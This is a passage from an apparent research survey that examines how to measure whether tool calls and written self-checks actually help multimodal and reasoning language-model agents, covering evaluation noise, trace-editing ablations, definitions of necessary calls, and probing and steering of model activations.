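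This noise could explain much of the example's result. A second attempt without the tool would fix 5 of the 40 failures, or 12.5%. If the model's calls were spread evenly over the failures, about 2.5 of the 6 repairs after a call would have happened anyway. A second attempt would also break 5 of the 60 successes. At that rate, it would break 2.5 of the 30 successes with a call, so the 3 observed harms are close to the number expected by chance.

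On average, this kind of noise adds equally to gains and harms, so it makes the gap less certain without biasing it. With 7 gains and 4 harms in 100 questions, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3.5 to +9.5 points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each answer once must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

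Ma and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which makes two identical runs agree almost completely. But the tool description changes the prompt, which can still change the answer to a question on which the model was undecided. A better baseline would be a second tool-free run with irrelevant text of similar length in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL's final repair rate particularly needs this baseline because, at 13.2%, it is close to the 12.5% that chance alone produced in the example. The researchers also had two students and Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the crop had helped in each repair. The students and Gemini agreed that it had helped in 174 of 187 repairs for Qwen3-VL but only 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the other 30 may have been lucky second attempts. The fall in Qwen2.5-VL's breakage rate, from 39.8% to 4.4%, is too large to be noise of this kind.

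The same problem affects comparisons between two trained models. Cui and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to do what a tool does. Among questions that a tool had helped to answer, they measured the share that the model trained with tools could solve unaided but the model trained without them could not. This share reached about 19% for questions where the image, at the resolution the model received, still contained the evidence. It stayed at about 2% where the evidence was lost, and they treat that 2% as the noise floor.

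That floor is probably too low for the other questions. If both models nearly always fail when the evidence is missing, their results will rarely differ. On questions that each model solves half the time, two equally good models would produce a share of 25% by chance. Cui and colleagues trained four models without tools, so they could measure the noise directly by repeating the count with two of those models.

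In the paired test, researchers can avoid most of the problem by using one set of runs to sort the questions and another to measure changes. They could run the model on each question eight times without the tool to find out which ones it usually fails, then run it another eight times with the tool and eight times without. Questions classed as failures through bad luck would recover equally often in both new sets of answers, so any difference in the recovery rate would come from making the tool available.

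## What does a single tool call contribute?

Comparing accuracy with and without a tool measures the average value of access across all questions, but it can't show what one call did. In an example from *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, an agent has to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. Before answering, it writes and runs a Python program that only loads the photograph and displays it again, without cropping or enlarging anything, so the call adds no visual information. A model without tools gets the answer right at the first attempt.

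### The same problems without tools

The study tested two agents that reason about images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both write code, and an interpreter runs it and returns an edited image, a number or some text. The agents answered questions from 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics.

The researchers also ran each agent with a prompt that forbade code and asked it to reason in words. For comparison, they also trained a "Pure-Text Reasoner", which sees the image but has never learned to call a tool. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on data from DeepEyesV2's training pool, after another model had rewritten the worked solutions without tool calls.

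Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by the same agent without tools, by the Pure-Text Reasoner, or by both. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%. The researchers conclude that tool access did not consistently expand what the agents could solve.

These percentages allow two attempts at every problem without tools. The benchmark-level results imply that, with tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 itself solved about 85% of the problems and Thyme itself about 91%.

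Thyme's figure is also weak evidence about what tool calls contribute, because Thyme rarely made any. It solved about 16,900 problems with tools available but called a tool on only 804 questions, so the 96.0% mostly compares two sets of answers written without a tool. Thyme solved roughly 1,460 problems with tools available that it failed when the prompt forbade them, and only about 36 of those solutions included a call. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every question, so its figure is much more informative.

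### Errors repaired and errors introduced

The researchers then looked only at questions with a call and compared each result with the same agent's result when tools were forbidden.

| Outcome | Tools forbidden | With a call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success kept | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Failure left | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Error repaired | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
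| Error introduced | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Most calls were made on problems the agent could already solve. Repairs and new errors were almost equal in number, as they would be by chance between two runs of an unchanged model. The table therefore doesn't establish that calls repaired 9.3% of DeepEyesV2's answers. The rates are similar when the Pure-Text Reasoner is used for comparison, with 9.6% for repairs and 10.4% for new errors.

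Thyme's mathematics results are the exception. It called a tool on just 123 problems, and about 27 answers went from wrong to right while 4 went from right to wrong, a split that chance would very rarely produce. The split against the Pure-Text Reasoner was 28 to 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that Thyme's few calls were often worth making.

### Informative calls that weren't needed

An outcome can improve after a tool call for reasons unrelated to the tool's output. The researchers therefore had a judge model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read every trace that contained one and decide whether the output was new, whether it was correct, and whether the agent used it properly. They combined these labels into four roles. The percentages below pool the published benchmark results.

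| Role | What it means | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant confirmation | The output repeats what the agent had already worked out | 50% | 5% |
| Genuine contribution | The output is new and correct, and the agent uses it correctly | 27% | 91% |
| Failed or non-contributory | The output is wrong or unusable | 20% | 2% |
| Misuse or other | Mainly outputs that the agent misread, or useful ones it ignored | 3% | 2% |

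With tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems in its "genuine contribution" group, and Thyme solved 79.4%. The researchers infer that an informative call is often unnecessary. In the outcome table, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme solved 61.7% and 75.3%, respectively, of all the questions on which they had called a tool when they had to answer without one, so the label did little to identify problems that required tools.

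The judge may also have found new information too often. Its prompt included a warning that new information should be rare, yet it found some in nearly all of Thyme's calls. The prompt also included the final score, which could have biased the labels. People checked a random 40% of the labeled traces. The paper reports "broad agreement", with most disputes in borderline cases, but gives no agreement rate, so readers can't compare this judge with the ones described earlier.

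### What a ban on tools also changes

Both agents learned to reason with code, so a prompt that forbids code puts them in an unfamiliar situation, which can itself hurt performance. Under the ban, Thyme solved about 220 fewer of MathVerse's 3,940 problems with diagrams. Calls can account for only 11 of these losses, because Thyme had used a tool on just 48 MathVerse problems. It had originally solved the other problems it lost without a call.

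The ban also made DeepEyesV2 write more on math problems. Its answers averaged 917 tokens without tools and 573 with them on MathVerse, and 1,626 and 904 on MathVision. Code apparently replaced several hundred tokens of written calculation, a benefit that a count of solved problems doesn't measure. The study finds no saving overall because DeepEyesV2 wrote far more with tools on other tasks, such as 354 tokens instead of 56 on V\* Bench.

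The Pure-Text Reasoner doesn't face an unfamiliar ban on tools, but it isn't a matched control. Its reinforcement learning used 30,000 of DeepEyesV2's 82,000 questions, chosen because a model answered them correctly only some of the time. A different model also wrote its worked solutions. The researchers call it a diagnostic reference and don't claim that training without tools is better. Ma and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by repeating the same training without the tool.

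### Keeping the call or keeping the result

The researchers edited finished traces to separate the call from its result, then had the agent write a new final answer. One edit kept the agent's code but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the invented trace from the start of this report, that would leave the program that sums the multiples but delete the 2418 it printed. The other edit removed the code and kept the result, which would leave 2418 with no program above it.

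The table gives DeepEyesV2's accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Full trace | Code kept, result empty | Result kept, code removed | Tools forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V\* Bench | 82.2% | 83.8% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| WeMath | 37.8% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| DynaMath | 57.6% | 57.5% | 48.4% | 57.9% |

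Emptying the tool's result usually reduced DeepEyesV2's performance only a little, while removing the code often reduced it a lot. The researchers conclude that the model's behavior depends more on the format of the call than on what the tool returns.

A less damning explanation is that code provides content as well as format. A program may contain the values that the agent read from a chart and the formula it chose, and the agent can often finish the calculation from these. The other edit leaves a number or an image with no explanation of where it came from. On four of the five benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 did worse with such an unexplained result than with no tools at all, so part of the loss must come from damage to the trace. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing steps for this reason and recommends resampling instead.

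Thyme seemed to show the opposite pattern, though most of the differences were tiny. In all four groups of tasks, the correctness of its answers changed less often when the edit kept the tool's result. But Thyme made only 16 calls in about 7,500 chart questions, so the edits could directly affect only 0.2% of those answers, yet correctness changed on about 4% under either edit. Most of those changes must have another cause, perhaps that Thyme generated new answers.

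Keeping the tool's result and keeping its code differed noticeably only on questions that involve reading text from images. Thyme used a tool on about one in eight of these questions, and its outcomes matched the full run on 99.0% of them when the result was kept and 96.5% when the code was kept. An enlarged image of small print contains information that the cropping code doesn't, which would explain the difference.

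### Replacing one image

Swapping a result for a misleading one does less damage to the trace than deleting it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* uses this method to score individual calls on multiple-choice questions about images. It stops the trace before a call, adds a marker that opens the answer, and reads the model's probability for each option. The *probability gap* is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. It then measures the gap again after the real crop, and once more after a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The *Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) of the call is

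VEG = gap after the real crop − gap after the wrong crop.

Suppose the gap is 0.1 before the call, 0.6 after the real crop and 0.5 after the wrong one. The gap rises by 0.5 with the real crop, but the crop's content accounts for only 0.1 of that rise. The table gives average results on V\* Bench.

| Model | Rise in gap, real crop | Rise in gap, wrong crop | Average VEG | Calls with VEG near zero |
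| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

For DeepEyes, an agent that preceded DeepEyesV2, the wrong crop produced 87% of the rise. Making a call moved the agent toward the right answer almost regardless of what the call returned. This is a serious problem for simpler scores such as the one in *TACO* (2026), which forces an answer just before and just after a call and takes the difference in reward as the call's value. That score would credit DeepEyes's crops with gains that an irrelevant crop also produces.

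VEG can be near zero because the model ignored the image or because its answer was nearly fixed before the call. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap already exceeded 0.95 before 64% of the calls, which left little room for a gain. VEG averaged 0.55 on the remaining calls, so the model did use its crops when its answer was less certain. Like other forced-answer tests, VEG misses delayed effects, such as a crop that leads to a better second crop.

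The researchers also replaced every crop in a rollout with a wrong one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for DeepEyes and Thyme on all five benchmarks, but on V\* Bench it fell from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3 and from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These two models often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another, and 84.8% of Mini-o3's rollouts reached the limit on calls. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss. The drop is good evidence that both models use the tool's output, but it overstates the value of the original crops because it includes accuracy lost to futile repeated calls.

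Training may affect how sensitive an agent is to the images its tools return. *CodeV* (2025) masks these images, replaces them with noise or removes them. DeepEyes and another agent, Pixel-Reasoner, hardly reacted. CodeV's own model, which was trained with a reward for the process as well as the answer, changed its reasoning and later tool calls much more.

### Definitions of a necessary call

A call can contribute something without being necessary. Researchers use at least three tests of necessity, and each answers a different question.

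The strictest approach removes the tool from the environment and runs the task again. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use it to decide which permissions an agent should have. For a tool t, a task and a set S of other available tools, they define

necessity of t = P(success with S and t available) − P(success with S available and t removed).

Because the agent starts over each time, it can look for another way to solve the task. The result applies to a tool rather than a single call, and it depends on S.

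A second approach is to skip one call and ask the model for the information the call was meant to provide. *AdaVDR* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that answers questions about videos by locating scenes and searching the web. Suppose the agent runs an image search to identify a person in blue. If the model can name the person from the video alone, the search was unnecessary. A call counts as necessary only if it returns useful information that the model can't recover without it.

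During reinforcement learning, Zhang, Fan and colleagues rewarded tool calls that found correct evidence, but halved the reward if the model could have recovered that evidence without the call. On VideoDR, a set of 100 questions, 76.2% of the resulting model's calls were necessary, compared with 54.6% for a version trained without the halving. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 59%.

The comparison is between two training methods, not between a model before and after training. The rise in the percentage of necessary calls isn't evidence of emergence, because the reward used the same criterion as the test. But the rise didn't come merely from making fewer calls. The average number of calls per question fell from about 12.7 to 10.7, while necessary calls rose from roughly 6.9 to 8.1 and other calls fell from 5.8 to 2.5. The other calls include those that returned nothing useful, so some of the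 improvement may come from better searches rather than better judgement about when to search.

In the third approach, researchers ask a judge model whether a call was needed. The judge doesn't rerun anything, so this takes little compute, but the verdict depends on the judge's instructions, such as whether double-checking counts as needed.

### Two calls for one fact

These tests can disagree even when each works perfectly. Suppose an agent needs an architect's birth year. It searches the web and then a database, and both return 1874. The agent answers correctly 90% of the time with either tool or both, and 10% of the time with neither.

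| Test | Web search | Database lookup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the tool, leave the other available | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the tool when the other is also missing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bypass the call, keep everything before it | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Judge that accepts double-checking | Justified | Justified |
| Judge that rejects double-checking | Justified | Unnecessary |

In the first row, neither tool matters on its own, although removing both would lower accuracy by 80 points. The bypass test credits the web search only because the search came first. If the order were reversed, the test would credit the other tool instead.

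*Shapley values* divide the credit among tools by averaging each tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. Here each tool adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 0.4, which adds up to the full 0.8. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that uses Shapley values to detect redundancy between steps. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of tools, because five tools can form 32 sets and ten can form 1,024.

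The best test depends on what the result will be used to decide. Someone who wants to cut costs can safely remove either tool in the example, but not both. Someone who wants to know whether the agent needed outside information at all should remove them together. A paper that reports a share of "necessary calls" should therefore state what remained available when it tested each call.

### Search and code agents

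Image tasks may understate what tools can do. The model already has the whole picture, so a crop can only make part of it easier to read. In other tasks, a search engine can return a fact the model has never seen, and a code interpreter can do a calculation the model would get wrong.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also removed whole tools from their trained agent. Accuracy on VideoDR fell from 66% to 53% without web search and to 58% without image search. Removing the tool that crops part of a frame lowered accuracy by only 1 point, although the agent seldom used it. The agent's accuracy therefore depended more on facts from outside the video than on closer views of it.

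The agent kept four-fifths of its accuracy without web search, which it normally used nearly five times per question. This fits with the high share of necessary calls, because a call can be the only source of one piece of information even when the agent can reach the final answer in other ways. On the researchers' own benchmark, VDR-EE, removing web search lowered the score by 11.2 points. They built that benchmark by discarding questions that a large model could answer without tools, so it favors tool use by design, unlike many of the image benchmarks.

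*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests the effect of individual documents in a search result. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps the earlier part of the trace, and replays the rest. This disrupts the trace less than removing a call, because a list of nine documents is still an ordinary search result. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent always makes the same choices from the same text or the researchers average over enough replays.

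In GSM8K tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents scored 21 to 28 points higher with real calculator results than with placeholders, though the placeholders may have exaggerated the difference. DeepEyesV2 lost far less with empty results. When the researchers limited the agents to one turn of tool calls with real results, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, and hardly changed for Qwen3-32B. Most of the calculator's measured benefit was therefore available in the first turn.

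*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) plants false values in the results of a search engine, a code executor and a second agent that summarizes documents. It measures how often six models adopt those values. For searches, it counts a trace only if the false value reached the model. An agent may make a search call and never receive the false value, and counting that trace would make the model appear to have ignored it.

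## Reading behaviours from a model's activations

A trace can mislead readers about whether a model is checking its work. In the octagon example, the model announced a more accurate calculation that had almost no influence on its answer. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown runs, the model later stopped commenting on failed attempts, although it may still have been comparing each one with the target. Some researchers therefore look for checking in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes.

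For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called an *activation* or hidden state. The next layer takes this list as input, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. An activation depends on all the text up to that point, so it can contain information that never appears in the model's output. It can also contain information the model never uses, which makes activations easy to overinterpret.

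### Probes, steering directions and autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b).

A linear probe computes a probability p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum w·h + b into a probability. With a two-number activation of (2, −1), weights of (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) applies a linear probe to the last token of a tool call to predict whether the call is wrong. Researchers often report a probe's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

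A *steering direction* is usually the average activation when a behavior is about to occur minus the average when it isn't. Researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes, or remove the direction from them, and record what changes. This tests whether changing the activations changes the output, whereas a probe shows only that they contain some information.

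Both methods need labels, but a *sparse autoencoder* can be trained without them. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and the reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on active features, so most features are zero at any moment. Researchers then name a feature after the text on which it is most active. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses one autoencoder to compare the features involved in a model's direct predictions with those involved in its written reasoning.

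### A direction for reflection

Zhu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The base model reflected in only 0.6% of its responses to MATH-500 problems. When the researchers gave it the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where that model wrote "wait", the rate rose to 18.6%. They take this as evidence that the base model has a hidden capacity for reflection. Some of the rise may come from style, because the inserted text has the chatty style of a model that often writes "wait".

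To find a direction, the researchers compared activations from the token just before "wait" with activations from similar tokens, such as full stops, that were not followed by reflection within 100 tokens. The two sets formed separate groups in both models. The researchers then steered several models along the difference between the two sets' average activations. The table shows accuracy and average response length on MATH-500.

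| Model | Unchanged | Reflection amplified | Reflection suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.1%, 4,755 tokens | 87.4%, 9,458 tokens | 83.2%, 3,716 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 92.7%, 3,585 tokens | 93.5%, 8,959 tokens | 91.2%, 2,439 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8%, 1,294 tokens | 56.8%, 2,671 tokens | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0%, 1,613 tokens | 57.7%, 2,887 tokens | Not reported |

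The distilled models gained at most about 3 points while using at least twice as many tokens. The other two models gained 12 and 14 points. Adding "wait" to the end of a short response helped Qwen2.5-7B much less (46.0%) and lowered Llama's accuracy to 40.1%, so steering with the direction does more than insert a word. But anything that helps a base model finish and format its answers can raise its score, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with prompt templates showed. Steering with a random direction of the same size would help rule out this explanation.

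A direction calculated from science questions also worked on mathematics, with almost the same gains for the distilled models. Zhu and colleagues also found that their directions differ from the model's vector for the word "wait". This difference doesn't support their inference that the directions encode something deeper than the word, because a direction that makes "wait" likely to come next need not resemble the vector the model uses when it reads the word. The study also provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds, because the fine-tuned model had learned from another model's reflective text.

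### Three attention heads that carry a check

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, with rewards for accuracy and format. The trained model lists its attempts in a fixed style and writes "(this works)" or, for example, "(not 28)" after each one. The researchers could therefore label every attempt by whether the first word inside the bracket was "this" or "not".

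The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 327,680 examples, using activations from just before the opening bracket. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. Adding the probes' directions to the activations could make the model accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one, but they show this only in individual examples.

In their main experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that produce the verdict. They focused on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution. The researchers switched off these 33 heads in 300 cases that the model had originally solved and accepted. The model then almost always failed to accept its correct solution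 and kept searching. Switching off just three of the heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. The researchers used random sets of three or 33 heads as controls.

This is unusually good evidence that a written check reflects actual checking. The verdict "This works" depended on attention heads that carry the target number forward, so it wasn't just a phrase the model attached to its last attempt. Every test case had a correct solution, so the test doesn't show how well the same heads prevent the model from accepting a wrong one.

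The researchers then tested the base model with a prompt containing five solutions in the trained model's style. Switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checks almost as reliably, but switching off the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. That is plausible, but they chose the three heads by studying the trained model, so a different small set might have worked as well in the base model.

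In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the same kind of intervention mostly delayed the check. The model marked a correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Larger models may therefore have several ways to check. Countdown is also easy to study because the prompt states the number each attempt must match, which is not true of most problems. The researchers don't claim to have found a general mechanism.

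### Behaviors found without labels

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, wanted to avoid choosing the behaviors in advance. They collected responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 500 MATH problems, split each response into steps, and took one activation from the break after each step. They then trained, without labels, a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations.

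GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers found the features that were most active for each class. They averaged the directions of the features specific to reflection and steered the model along that average. On the 2025 AIME, the model averaged 90.5 reflective steps without steering, 58.6 at the strongest suppression and 166.9 at the strongest amplification. Steering along the same direction also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

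They also searched for a direction related to confidence by finding the features that most reduced the entropy of the model's predictions. This search needed no behavior labels, although they still had to decide what to look for. Steering along the resulting direction cut reflective steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. Most of the reflection was therefore unnecessary on this small test, though a few useful checks could have been lost without changing the score much.

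The directions clearly affect the model's output, but they may only control how the model opens each step. The researchers took them from the last layer, whose output directly determines the next token, and applied them at the breaks between steps. With the confidence direction, fewer steps started with "Wait" and more started with numbers. A model that doesn't write "Wait" may be less likely to continue with a reflective sentence. To separate an effect on opening words from an effect on reflection itself, the researchers could block words such as "Wait" and test whether the reflection direction still changes how often the model repairs an inserted error.

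### The decision to call a tool

A tool call is easier to define than reflection because it begins with a fixed marker. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B in a mode without written reasoning, where the first token of the response shows whether the model is making a call. Because long prompts contain many things that could influence this decision, the researchers built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept the pairs in which the model made a call for the first verb but not the second, and used 300 to find a direction in the model's activations and 200 to test it.

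The researchers first copied activations from the "write" version of a prompt into the "discuss" version, one layer and position at a time. Copying only the layer 24 activation at the last prompt token produced a tool call in every test pair. They call the average difference between the two versions' activations at this point the *tool-call vector*. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts' activations raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts' activations lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

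The vector also worked for tools that weren't used to build it. It switched the decision in every test pair for web search, database queries and email, while a random vector of the same size switched none. These tests kept the one-verb design, and the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each tool. A harder test used customer-service conversations with up to 43 tools and more than 15,000 tokens of context. Subtracting the original vector in these conversations prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied with text. A random vector changed the decision in at most 1.5% of cases. The results for long conversations probably better reflect how strong the vector's effect would be in ordinary use.

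Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt already creates a strong tendency to call the tool and that "discuss" suppresses it, rather than "write" creating a signal to call. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call, with the following results.

| Prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the template for writing calls | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
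| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The template alone makes a tool call almost certain, and the other parts of the prompt make the decision depend on the request. In the complete prompt, a verb like "discuss" lowers the probability of a call by about 85 percentage points compared with a neutral request, while "write" could raise it by at most 15. When the researchers broke down the network's computations into features, those more active for "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active for "write". Removing the effect of five suppressing features raised the call rate on the "discuss" prompts only from 0% to 25.5%, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

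The pattern appeared in all seven models tested, although the vector transferred less well in Granite-3.3-8B. It suggests that when the call rate rises during training, the model may have learned to suppress calls less often, or to respond more strongly to the template, without learning anything new about when a tool is useful. The study can't show which happens, because it compares finished models rather than training checkpoints. It also doesn't assess whether the calls were appropriate.

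Other studies look for signs that a tool is needed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labels a task as needing a tool if the model fails it without one. Probes applied before the response began predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Basing the label on an outcome rather than on wording is an advantage, but a probe could do well just by recognizing difficult questions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe for whether a tool is needed and another for whether the model calls it, since a model can have information that a tool is needed and still not call it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for the decision about whether to call a tool before the written reasoning starts, then alters the activations to see how the reasoning changes. If the decision comes first, a sentence explaining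 why a search is needed may be a justification written after the fact.

### Features that respond to words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious objection to this kind of evidence. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by checking which features are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. But reasoning text contains more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that responds only to these phrases would pass the test.

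The objection starts from the fact that an autoencoder's sparsity penalty can keep a cue word and discard most of the reasoning in the same activation. Suppose the activation for a reasoning step has a value of 3 along one direction that represents "wait". The rest of the reasoning varies from step to step, so it is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical value of 0.3 in each. The two parts are equally large overall. A penalty that reduces every value by 0.5, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves 2.5 for "wait" but removes about nine-tenths of the other values. The researchers prove a general version of this for a simplified model and use it only to motivate their experiments.

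Researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each one, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text. When they added a few of each feature's most activating tokens to the web text, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

That range includes small effects, since the researchers counted any rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations. They also used each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Across the 14 combinations in their main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations), with an average of 44%. These shares are still high enough to make a feature's activity on reasoning text poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

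They examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation for each feature, then spent up to ten rounds looking for counterexamples. It tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning text so that the text no longer activated it. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

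The test is so strict that a feature that plays a real part in reconsidering an answer would fail if it also responded to the word "wait", which usually signals reconsideration. A language model with ten rounds might also find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the procedure on features with a well-established meaning would show whether any can pass.

The researchers also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B to see if reasoning improved. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6% when one feature was amplified and to 20.2% with another. They had increased each feature by twice its highest normal activity, so these drops may show only that a large enough increase disrupts the model.

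Ma, Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing their activity on two kinds of text. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, and the result doesn't directly cover Lee and colleagues' attention heads or the tool-call vector. The result applies more closely to the reflection features in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors*. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues selected those features by comparing steps within reasoning traces, which removes some differences in style.

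### Probes for failed reasoning

A probe that predicts something real may not identify what researchers want to know. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3 models would answer difficult mathematics problems correctly. They also restarted wrong traces from many points to find out why each had failed. In some traces, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In others, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. In the rest, one step ended nearly all chance of success.

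The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier using only eleven properties of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of verification sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Without the text classifier for comparison, 0.81 would have looked like much stronger evidence about the model's internal state.

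The probe also missed one kind of failure more often than the other. With the larger model, it rated the answer as more likely right than wrong in 81% of traces ruined by one step, but in only 47% of traces that were still recoverable. A second probe, trained differently on activations from the same layers, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. One probe's ranking therefore may not show how the model distinguishes them.

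Finding the step that ruined a trace was harder still. In ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step never beat a rule that always guessed the same relative position, late in the trace. Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training setups, so the activations probably contain some information about the step. The labels were noisy because each came from only a few restarts. Subhnil and colleagues conclude that the tested probes failed, not that the activations lack the information.

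### Breaking the circle

Suppose a keyword rule marks 30 of 100 passages as checks, but ten of these are only verbal habits, and the rule misses five silent checks. A probe trained on the rule's labels could score 100% against them on new passages while repeating both kinds of mistake. A probe trained on a judge model's labels could likewise repeat the judge's mistakes. High accuracy is even less surprising when the label is the next word, because the activation has to contain the information that determines that word.

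The best labels for a probe don't depend on how the model describes its work. In Countdown, for example, a short program can calculate whether an attempt reaches the target. The informative cases are correct attempts after which the model writes "not". If the probe classifies these attempts as correct, the activation contains the result of comparing the attempt with the target. If it classifies them as incorrect, it may only be predicting the word the model is about to write. For other kinds of problem, researchers can get similar labels by inserting errors into correct solutions.

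Several further tests can expose a probe that depends on wording:

- **Paraphrase.** Researchers rewrite a check without its usual phrases. In the invented trace, the probe should still respond to "The program gives 2,418, which does not match."
- **Token insertion.** Researchers add "wait" or "let me verify" to passages without a check. The probe's output should hardly change.
- **A text baseline.** A classifier trained on words, length and position should do clearly worse than the probe.
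- **Steering.** Removing the direction should reduce the repair of inserted errors, and not just the use of "wait". A random direction of the same size should have little effect.

A probe trained on a late checkpoint may fail on an early one either because the behavior was absent or because the model represented it along a different direction. Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but each probe may pick up a different property of the text.

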